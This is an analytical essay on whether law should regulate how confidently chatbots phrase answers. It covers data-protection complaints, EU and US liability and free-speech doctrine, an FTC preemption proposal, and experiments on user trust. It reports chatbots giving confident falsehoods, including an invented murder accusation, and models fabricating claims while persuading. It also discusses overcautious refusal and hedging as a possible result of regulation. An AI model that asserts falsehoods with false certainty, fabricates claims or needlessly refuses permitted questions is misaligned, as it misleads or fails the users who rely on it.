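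Lawfare, a legal publication, objects that it is unclear how the government expects a language model to determine whether an analysis is factually accurate. This is a serious problem for the requirement to be truthful, but a less serious one for the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, because a system can detect that its answers disagree without identifying the right one.

### Complaints under data protection law

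The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against ChatGPT. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), a public figure asked the chatbot for his own date of birth and repeatedly received wrong information. Noyb said OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data because correction was not possible. The group also objected that ChatGPT had not told users it lacked the information, so the complaint concerns false certainty as well as inaccuracy.

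Noyb's next complaint, made in Norway in March 2025, was about ChatGPT's claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports. The invented story included his full name and details resembling his real life. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the case by October 2026. Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If so, a confident presentation could help bring a hallucination under data protection law.

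These complaints have produced little enforcement. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports only one final decision by a European authority about ChatGPT's launch period, a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024. The violations it lists include training without a legal basis and a lack of age checks, but not false answers. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. At that point, the court had not published its reasons, and the authority could still appeal.

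Even successful complaints would cover only statements about identifiable people. A wrong Isa limit or drug dose is not personal data.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. Courts must consider a product's presentation when deciding whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so a chatbot's confident tone could be relevant.

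Wachter and colleagues expected the directive to do little about careless speech because its drafts covered only death, personal injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The adopted text keeps those limits, though personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A child harmed by a wrong dose might have a claim, but a saver with a tax penalty would not. Purely financial losses can be severe. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a Danish man is suing OpenAI because, he says, he stopped paying rent on ChatGPT's advice and became homeless. Losing a tenancy this way would probably fall outside the directive.

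Claimants also face a dispute over whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In *KRONE* (2021), decided under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The claimant's skin had reacted badly after she followed a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's answers to that column. A claimant would reply that the software is the product and that it generated the dangerous advice itself.

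The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Wachter and colleagues had doubted that it would cover careless speech, since claimants would have needed to show concrete harm.

### Who decides what is true

Critics of a truth duty worry that a government could use it to impose official opinions. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty they propose concerns how a company investigates, debates and justifies claims, and does not prescribe a fixed set of beliefs. Mittelstadt adds in the University of Oxford release that the limits a few large companies place on their models already risk giving those companies the power to decide which sources are reliable and "ultimately what is true".

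That is a good argument against leaving the decision to companies, but it leaves open who would choose the people consulted and what would count as ground truth when they disagree. The American procurement order shows that this worry is realistic. It requires truthfulness but also describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology that threatens reliable AI, and a later president could choose a different target. In the United States, a truth duty for consumer products would also face constitutional limits on regulating speech. A duty only to express certainty honestly carries less of this risk, because a regulator could test compliance on questions with undisputed answers, such as tax limits.

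Another objection is that companies would avoid risk by repeating the majority view. Wachter and colleagues consider this a fault of present systems, which favour the statements that appear most often in their training text. They would require a range of representative sources. But variety can make an answer less accurate, for example by giving a discredited medical theory equal space. The definition of careless speech partly allows for this by focusing on well-established debates and on topics with a known bias towards one viewpoint, though someone would still have to decide which debates qualify.

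A duty of truthfulness could also make chatbots refuse more questions. The paper comes closest to addressing this in its criticism of existing safety limits, which can stop a model from discussing atrocities against minorities and so help to erase them from the historical record. On that reasoning, excessive refusal is a harm that the law should avoid. But a strict duty of accuracy would encourage refusal, since a company cannot be liable for a false answer that its chatbot never gives. The ask-twice safeguard likewise withheld some correct answers along with wrong ones. Under a duty to signal certainty honestly, the chatbot could still give those answers and mark them as doubtful.

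## The view that the law should not regulate how answers sound

Free-speech groups, free-market writers and some legal scholars think companies should decide how their chatbots talk and users should decide what to believe. They accept that chatbots make confident mistakes, and many would let the law punish a company that lies about its product. But they don't want officials to help decide how answers are worded. Most of them were writing about rules on accuracy or harmful content, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to tone.

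### Competition between sources

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that regulators tend to exaggerate the dangers of new media. When radio was new, people feared that it would distort public opinion, and the US communications regulator (FCC) later required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. The FCC dropped the rule in 1987, after other sources of information had multiplied. Zhang proposes that policymakers regulate only where competition among information sources can't achieve the same result.

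Chatbots compete with one another, and users can easily switch between them. Chatbots also compete with search engines, newspapers, websites and books, any of which may contradict a wrong answer. Zhang's argument requires only some users to check answers critically, because a company that lets its answers deteriorate will lose those users to a rival.

The Isa question supports this argument but also shows its limit. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the £25,000 figure that ChatGPT and Copilot accepted, so a saver who tried a second chatbot would have had a good chance of finding the mistake. But competition corrects an error only when somebody compares sources, and an assured answer like ChatGPT's makes that seem unnecessary. Zhang's argument also depends on critical users recognising when quality falls, which they can't do if they don't notice the errors.

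Zhang considers the objection that people will come to rely too heavily on chatbots and stop checking their answers. Zhang replies that customers become loyal to a brand because it is good, and that critical customers will leave if it gets worse. Zhang adds that markets respond to the relationship between competitors and "very little, if at all" to the quality of a particular commodity. This will not satisfy anyone who wants consumer law to protect the individual saver. Zhang also quotes earlier research suggesting that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people rely on it more. If so, competition could reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

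The evidence that users are critical is weak. Zhang cites an experiment in which people more often judged news headlines to be inaccurate when AI had written them. This was true of accurate headlines as well as false ones, which suggests general distrust more than skill at spotting errors. People may also be less suspicious of an answer to their own question than of a headline.

Competition could even make the tone worse. Zhang cites Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots publicly by users' votes on competing answers, as a sign of a healthy market. But a company that wants votes has to give people answers they like, and the raters in Zhou and colleagues' data disliked expressions of doubt. A market can reward a chatbot for hiding uncertainty if users can't see how the missing caveat harmed them.

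Zhang does support requiring companies to disclose how their models perform, in a form that consumers can understand and act on and that experts can verify. Auditors would check the disclosures, not the answers. A duty to publish error rates for tax or medical questions would fit this scheme well, and it would give competing companies a reason to improve accuracy, which users can't judge for themselves.

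### What plain answers are worth

For someone with water coming through the ceiling, "Turn the valve clockwise until it stops" is more useful than three sentences about how plumbing varies between homes. Plain answers matter most to people who read slowly, are in a hurry or are working in a second language. And if every answer had a caveat, users could no longer rely on caveats to distinguish the system's guesses from the facts it reliably gets right.

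Zhang predicts that a rigid duty to tell the truth would turn ChatGPT into "SorryGPT", which offers users apologies without meaningful content. If a regulator fined companies for answers that sound too sure but never for answers that sound too doubtful, the easiest way to comply would be to hedge everything.

Supporters of regulation can answer that a rule could also count needless doubt as a fault. They can add that a short, clear sentence can express doubt honestly, as in "I'm not sure of this year's limit, so check the government's website." Hedges may still slow readers down or put them off correct answers, and experiments can measure how often that happens, but this risk does not make every admission of doubt bad writing.

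Opponents add that users can choose a style for themselves. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, note that people can give a chatbot custom instructions, supply their own sources and ask again if they dislike an answer. But people who think to ask for every doubt to be spelled out already suspect that the answer may be unreliable, so the default style matters most for people who don't suspect this. Asking may not help much either, since the extra doubt that Ulmer and colleagues got by instructing models was not necessarily better placed.

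Companies have made some progress on reliability without a law. Zhang credits them with voluntary error notices, feedback buttons and published reports on risk. OpenAI's newer small model gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than the older one, which is better evidence of progress. But Kalai and colleagues found that most of the tests companies use to compare models still reward guessing.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

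In the United States, a rule on tone would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits how the government can restrict speech but not what OpenAI can tell its own chatbot to say. A company challenging such a rule would first have to show that the Constitution protects the chatbot's answers or its users' access to them.

The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they are.

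Conway limited that ruling to "this stage" of the case and allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. This left open a constitutional defence that doesn't require the chatbot or its maker to be the speaker. The free-speech group FIRE, which supported an immediate appeal, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court decided the question, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

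The case for First Amendment protection rests on earlier decisions about other media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court gave video games full protection, although what a player sees depends on what the player does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that social media platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, even if they use algorithms to do it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that developers make similar judgements when they choose training text, collect ratings and write instructions. They add that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, including information that the government thinks is false.

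Supporters of regulation can reply that no person at OpenAI chose to tell the saver that £25,000 was fine. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* about whether a person has made an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove. The argument about developers' judgement is also risky for the company. If OpenAI tells a court that its chatbot's confident tone is an editorial decision, it can hardly tell a consumer regulator that the tone is an accident of training. An argument based on users' rights avoids that problem and is probably safer for a company.

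### Whether a rule on tone regulates content

American courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of what it communicates. The US Supreme Court's latest major decision on the subject is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them, challenged a state ban on therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and they sent the case back for a stricter review than the lower courts had given it.

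The majority repeated that each person has the right to decide "how best to speak". It also restated that a law based on the content of speech must generally pass strict scrutiny. Under this test, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

A rule on tone differs from a limit on a loudspeaker's volume, though a state might defend both as limits on the manner of speaking. An official can measure volume without understanding the words, but to decide whether an answer is overconfident, the official has to read it and find out whether the system had good grounds for it. The three digital rights groups make the same point about accuracy standards, which nobody can apply without examining what a system said. Certainty is also part of an answer's meaning, since the saver learns something different from "The limit is £25,000"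 than from "I think the limit is £25,000".

A rule on tone would therefore probably count as content-based, but it need not favour one side of a debate. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question". She said the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when a law poses no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas. There is little such danger in requiring a system to express doubt about a tax limit it often gets wrong, but a good deal in requiring doubt about vaccine safety or the causes of climate change, because the government would be deciding which claims should sound settled. Supporters' best reply is to confine the rule to questions with undisputed answers. But only two justices took Kagan's position, and they left the question open.

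*Chiles* also matters for advice given in words. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, but the majority answered that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it conduct. A state that described a chatbot's answer as a "product function" would probably get a similar response, if the answer is speech at all. The majority also refused to treat "substandard care" as a category of speech that states may freely censor.

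This weakens the comparison with a doctor's duty to warn patients of risks. American informed-consent laws usually escape strict scrutiny because they accompany a physical procedure that would be an assault without consent, and a chatbot performs no procedure. In a malpractice suit, the claimant has to prove a breach of duty and an injury that the breach caused, and the majority said that such demanding proof can leave "breathing room" for speech. Allowing suits after someone has been harmed is therefore constitutionally safer than prescribing in advance how answers must sound. Justice Jackson, the sole dissenter, thought states should keep their power over medical care when the treatment consists of talking. Her approach would strengthen the case for regulation, but mainly of licensed professionals.

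### Commercial speech and compelled warnings

States have more freedom to regulate commercial speech, mainly speech that proposes a sale, and may ban it when it is misleading. OpenAI's advertisements for ChatGPT are commercial speech, and so are an airline chatbot's statements about its own fares. An answer to a question about Isas doesn't propose a sale. Charging for a subscription doesn't make the answer commercial speech, just as charging for a newspaper doesn't make its articles commercial speech. The digital rights groups accept that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims and billing, but deny that selling a chatbot makes its answers commercial.

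A state could respond that the flat wording also implies that ChatGPT is reliable, which resembles an advertising claim, and try to regulate it on that basis. No court appears to have accepted this argument for an ordinary chatbot answer. It would be stronger for shopping advice on which the company earns a commission.

Fraud is another limited exception. The Supreme Court noted in *Chiles* that it had refused to extend the traditional exceptions for fraud and defamation to false statements in general. A company has no constitutional defence if it knowingly deceives people for money, but an honest mistake is not fraud, even if it is stated confidently.

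Compelling a company to add something is often easier than forbidding it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose the possible costs. Under the ruling, a state may compel factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

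*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that rule. California had required some pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded services that included abortion, and unlicensed centres to post notices saying that they were unlicensed. Many of the centres opposed abortion. The Court ruled against both requirements. The licence notice was factual, but California had not shown that people were being misled, and the notice was too burdensome. A state that wanted to require warnings on chatbots would therefore need evidence of a problem, even if the warnings were true.

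### Three sample rules

A fixed banner saying that answers may be wrong is the most likely of the three sample rules to survive in court. Its statement is true and undisputed. Companies already display similar warnings, so they would find it hard to complain of the burden. They could still argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply because the banner accompanies answers that aren't commercial speech. The state would reply that the banner describes the service, as a product label does. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the "prominent and persistent" disclaimers that the FTC might demand about a model's ideological aims, and compare them to a government notice on a newspaper. But they also say that some disclosure rules would be more likely to survive in court than the FTC's proposal.

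A required confidence label on each answer would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, though much would depend on its wording. "In tests, this system answered 70% of questions like this correctly" is a fact about a product if someone has run the tests, whereas "70% sure" is an estimate about one answer, which the company may have no reliable way of making. If a state forced a company to publish a number the company didn't believe, it could hardly call that number factual. On a question such as whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, the label would also look like a ruling on a political dispute. Supporters would do best to limit labels to measured error rates on factual subjects.

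A ban on unwarranted certainty is the rule least likely to survive a court challenge. It forbids speech rather than requiring more of it, and enforcing it would require judging what each answer said. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why banners, published error rates and lawsuits were not enough. It would also have to address the correct answers that companies would hedge or withhold to avoid liability. Supporters could narrow the ban to material falsehoods that a company knows its chatbot states as fact, and that cause real losses. That version would be more likely to survive, but it would add little to existing law on fraud and deceptive practices.

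All of this assumes that chatbot answers have constitutional protection. If the courts decide they don't, a state would need only a rational basis for any of the three rules.

### Free expression in Europe

European law protects free expression but distinguishes less sharply between content-based rules and other rules. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. A government may restrict that freedom if the restriction has a clear basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as protecting health or other people's rights, and is necessary in a democratic society. Courts weigh the restriction against its purpose.

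European courts tend to give governments more latitude over commercial expression than American courts do. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld limits on advertising a mineral water as low in salt or sodium, even where the claim was literally true, because it could mislead shoppers. Under that approach, a compulsory banner on AI answers would probably survive a legal challenge easily, and a well-tested confidence label might survive one too.

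A general ban on false certainty would be more doubtful, because a company must be able to foresee what the law forbids. European courts also protect disputed claims about science. Swiss courts had used a law on unfair competition to bar a researcher from describing microwaved food as a danger to health, and in *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998) the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the researcher's favor. A European court would ask whether a ban on false certainty was proportionate, whereas an American court would start from a strong presumption against it.

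### The federal effort to override state laws

An American state that passed a rule on tone might also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he attacked the "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" for AI. According to Tech Policy Press, the order provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and for the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FTC had to explain when federal law displaces state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

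The FTC responded with a proposed policy statement in July 2026, which the commissioners approved for publication by two votes to none. In it, the agency applied its theory of deception to companies that steer their outputs away from accuracy to satisfy a state law. It reasoned that a state law requiring them to do so would conflict with Section 5, and concluded that such a law is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it without expressly saying so.

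The agency's example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination". Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed those rules.

The FTC's argument could apply to a state rule on tone, although it was not aimed at one. Changing "The limit is £20,000" to "I think the limit is £20,000" arguably alters a truthful output. Supporters of such a rule would reply that a hedge makes an answer more truthful when the system is often wrong about similar questions. A state rule requiring a banner would be safer from the FTC's argument because a banner does not change the answer, but a federal disclosure standard from the FCC could still override that rule.

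The proposal also undermines its own claim that state and federal law conflict. According to Reed Smith, a company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing, repeatedly and conspicuously, that its system puts other objectives first. If so, the company could often obey both a state law and the FTC by telling users what it had done. The State Attorneys General likewise argue that state and federal AI laws can coexist. EPIC (2026) adds that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that the FTC has no authority to override state laws.

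People who want the law to leave style alone have little reason to welcome the FTC's approach, because the agency itself would judge outputs. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, compares the proposal to the agency's failed 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, and complains that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. Supporters of state rules could face the same complaint if they acted before they had evidence that confident wording misleads people.

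Public comments closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) then listed the FTC as processing them. The law firm Steptoe notes that the agency framed the document as guidance, not a rule. Even if the FTC adopted it unchanged, a company seeking to escape a state law on tone would still have to persuade a court that the two conflict.

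## Does confident, fluent wording mislead people?

A rule on tone needs a factual basis as well as a legal one. Its supporters have to show that confident or fluent wording makes people more likely to believe wrong answers, beyond the effect of those answers being plausible and hard to check.

People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to take in. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed readers short claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Readers more often judged the easy-to-read claims to be true. Repeating a claim has a similar effect. People also treat a speaker's confidence as evidence. In 2007, Tenney and colleagues found that people judging court testimony gave more credit to confident witnesses, but that a mistake damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure about it.

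That correction depends on discovering the mistake, which a chatbot's user may never do. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polished answers for reliable ones, partly because they carry over expectations from human conversation and partly because checking takes time and effort. Their argument draws heavily on research about people and older machines, so it needs testing on AI answers.

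### How sure people are of AI answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that an AI answer was right. Each participant saw 40 questions, taken from academic multiple-choice tests or a trivia collection, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The researchers could calculate each model's internal probability that its answer was right, but participants saw only the text.

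To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They averaged these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The average gap was much larger for participants than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5's internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results for the other two models were similar, and people who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

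These figures don't yet show that the wording caused people to overestimate the models. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that handles easy questions well would overestimate its accuracy on these questions, however the answers were worded.

A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the wording. The models wrote explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose at each step. The data were more than 100 times as likely if each step made a difference than if none did. But the models changed the content as well as the tone. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about two carts that collide and stick together, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, so participants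 may have reacted to bad physics as well as to the hedge. The shortest versions, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", avoid this problem, but the main comparisons pool them with the longer ones.

Length separately affected participants' confidence, which was higher after they read GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) than its short ones (34 words). But the long explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than a bare statement of about nine words did. A rule that covered only expressions of certainty would therefore miss part of what makes an answer convincing.

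Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their responses matched the model's. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Following the model was therefore sensible for most of them, even though the model was often wrong. People can accept a wrong answer because they have nothing better to go on, so a high rate of acceptance doesn't prove that the tone misled them.

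### Changing the tone and keeping the content

A cleaner test would give different people the same answer in different tones. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short text about a social situation, along with one AI explanation to judge, which ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail.

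The researchers then changed a few words to make the explanation hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
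|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone had a statistically significant effect on the first measure but not on the other two. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny but leaves agreement and trust largely unchanged. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which people found hardest to spot regardless of tone.

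Across all tones, participants flagged 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also wrongly flagged 16% of the sound explanations. The percentages in the table are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so they must include the sound ones. A confident tone may therefore have made people less suspicious of good reasoning as well as bad, and some of the fall in flagging could be fewer false alarms.

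The unchanged trust ratings are also weak evidence that tone is harmless. Participants who missed an error gave trust ratings about 1.1 points higher than those who caught one. If confident wording makes one more person in ten miss an error, average trust should rise by only about 0.1 points. That is close to the difference in the table between hedged and confident explanations, and it would be hard to detect in a study of this size.

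These were moral judgements, on which people often have a view before they read the explanation. The Isa saver had asked a factual question and had no instinct about the right figure. Park and colleagues also told participants to look for errors, which a saver at home has no particular reason to do. Confident wording might affect such a saver more, but this experiment can't establish that.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

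An explanation can make an answer persuasive even without words like "definitely". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

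The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The main measure was "false trust":

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
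|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The results are less negative than that summary. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about four, which is about four answers, since each condition had roughly 100 wrong ones. Full reasoning didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers, and false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

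Another result from the same experiment gives more support to the worry about persuasive prose. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, yet their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). They seem to have judged answers by the quality of the explanation, which was a poor guide. However, they rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was right, so the decision may have influenced the rating.

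Palod and colleagues varied what participants read, but not how certain it sounded. Their experiment is therefore relevant to fluent explanations in general, but it can't isolate the effect of a confident tone.

### Medical answers

Studies of medical advice show more clearly that people can't tell good AI answers from poor ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. GPT-3 also answered the questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy.

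In the main comparison, 96 people without medical training read answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate AI answers. They were also about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice, with average scores of 3.85 and 3.68 out of 5. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

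Readers found the AI answers easier to understand, whether or not the physicians considered them accurate. This fits the psychology of fluency, since the doctors had typed quick replies with spelling mistakes and broken sentences, while GPT-3 had written tidy prose. But the answers also differed in content, and their scores on a standard readability formula didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that style caused the higher ratings.

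It provides even less evidence that certainty misleads people. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor wrote "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". The doctor sounded certain, while the AI's cautious answer was misleading because it made an unsuitable operation seem like a reasonable option.

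Shekar and colleagues' "low accuracy" category includes answers that physicians thought doubtful as well as plainly wrong ones, since three ratings of "maybe" were enough to put an answer there. *But it sounded confident*, another study of medical advice from chatbots, found that participants largely agreed with one another about accurate answers but varied in their reactions to inaccurate ones. They were very sceptical in some scenarios, but in others many of them agreed with the bad advice, so whether people spot an error apparently depends a good deal on what the error is.

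### Dense factual claims and political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that how much information an AI appears to give may matter more than its rhetorical style. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. In most conversations, the researchers had told the model to change the person's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive one.

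Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values moved opinion less than those given the simple instruction. Across strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

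The most persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the accurate share of its claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's later training between the two versions, so an ordinary product update can change persuasiveness and accuracy at the same time.

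Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. When they told one large model to make information up, its accuracy fell further, but it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because the model runs out of accurate ones. It is not inevitable, because training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive.

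The result is a problem for a rule on tone. In the conditions the researchers found most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or six or seven false claims. The average conversation contained about one false claim. Adding "I think" to some of those sentences would leave the reader with the same amount of detail. A duty to check factual claims would address the problem more directly, but it would require deciding what is true, which is difficult.

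But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary how certain the models sounded, so their results don't rule out an effect of tone. They also studied political opinions, and measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they came to believe something false. A person who asks ChatGPT about an Isa usually gets a single answer from a system that hasn't been instructed to persuade.

Citations may have a similar effect to dense facts. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who were right on their own resisted wrong AI advice 92% of the time when they thought none of its citations supported it, but only 35% when they thought at least one did.

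### What people do in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the questions and ask people to judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied how users replied to chatbots' answers in 98,007 real conversations, which the users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. An AI model sorted the replies, counting a question such as "What is your source?" as checking the answer, saying it was wrong as challenging it, and carrying on as accepting it.

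Of the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable answer, 29% checked or challenged it. Biswas and Lin found no drop in this share after answers with strong expressions of certainty, so confident wording did not appear to make people more accepting. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 0.96 times as high when an answer contained confident wording (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). The ratio of challenging to accepting was slightly higher, at 1.08 times (1.05 to 1.11).

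Users checked answers a little more when the wording was uncertain, at 1.10 times the usual ratio. The effect is small but in the same direction as in Park and colleagues' experiment. The topic and purpose of a conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did. Users also differed greatly. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, people checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers they engaged with.

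This is the best evidence against a strong effect of tone in everyday use, but it has serious gaps. Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were right. If confident answers in these conversations were wrong more often, users should have challenged them more, so a small increase in challenges could hide a real loss of vigilance. The software also searched only for explicit expressions of certainty, so it would have missed "The limit is £25,000", although people also take such plain statements as confident.

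Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user replied to it, so their data may also leave out the people of most interest. Someone who believes a confident answer and closes the app leaves no reply to classify, and neither does someone who leaves to check a government website. Users who stay to argue are probably more critical than those who leave satisfied.

### From ratings to decisions

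Consumer law is usually concerned with whether a practice affects people's behavior, but most of this research measures what they say. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as an action, such as adopting a wrong answer, distinct from the feeling of trust. Someone facing a deadline can follow a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that researchers often assume people check less when they trust more, but that the studies it reviews did not test this directly in everyday chatbot use. A high trust rating would therefore be weak evidence of a changed decision in an FTC case or under the AI Act.

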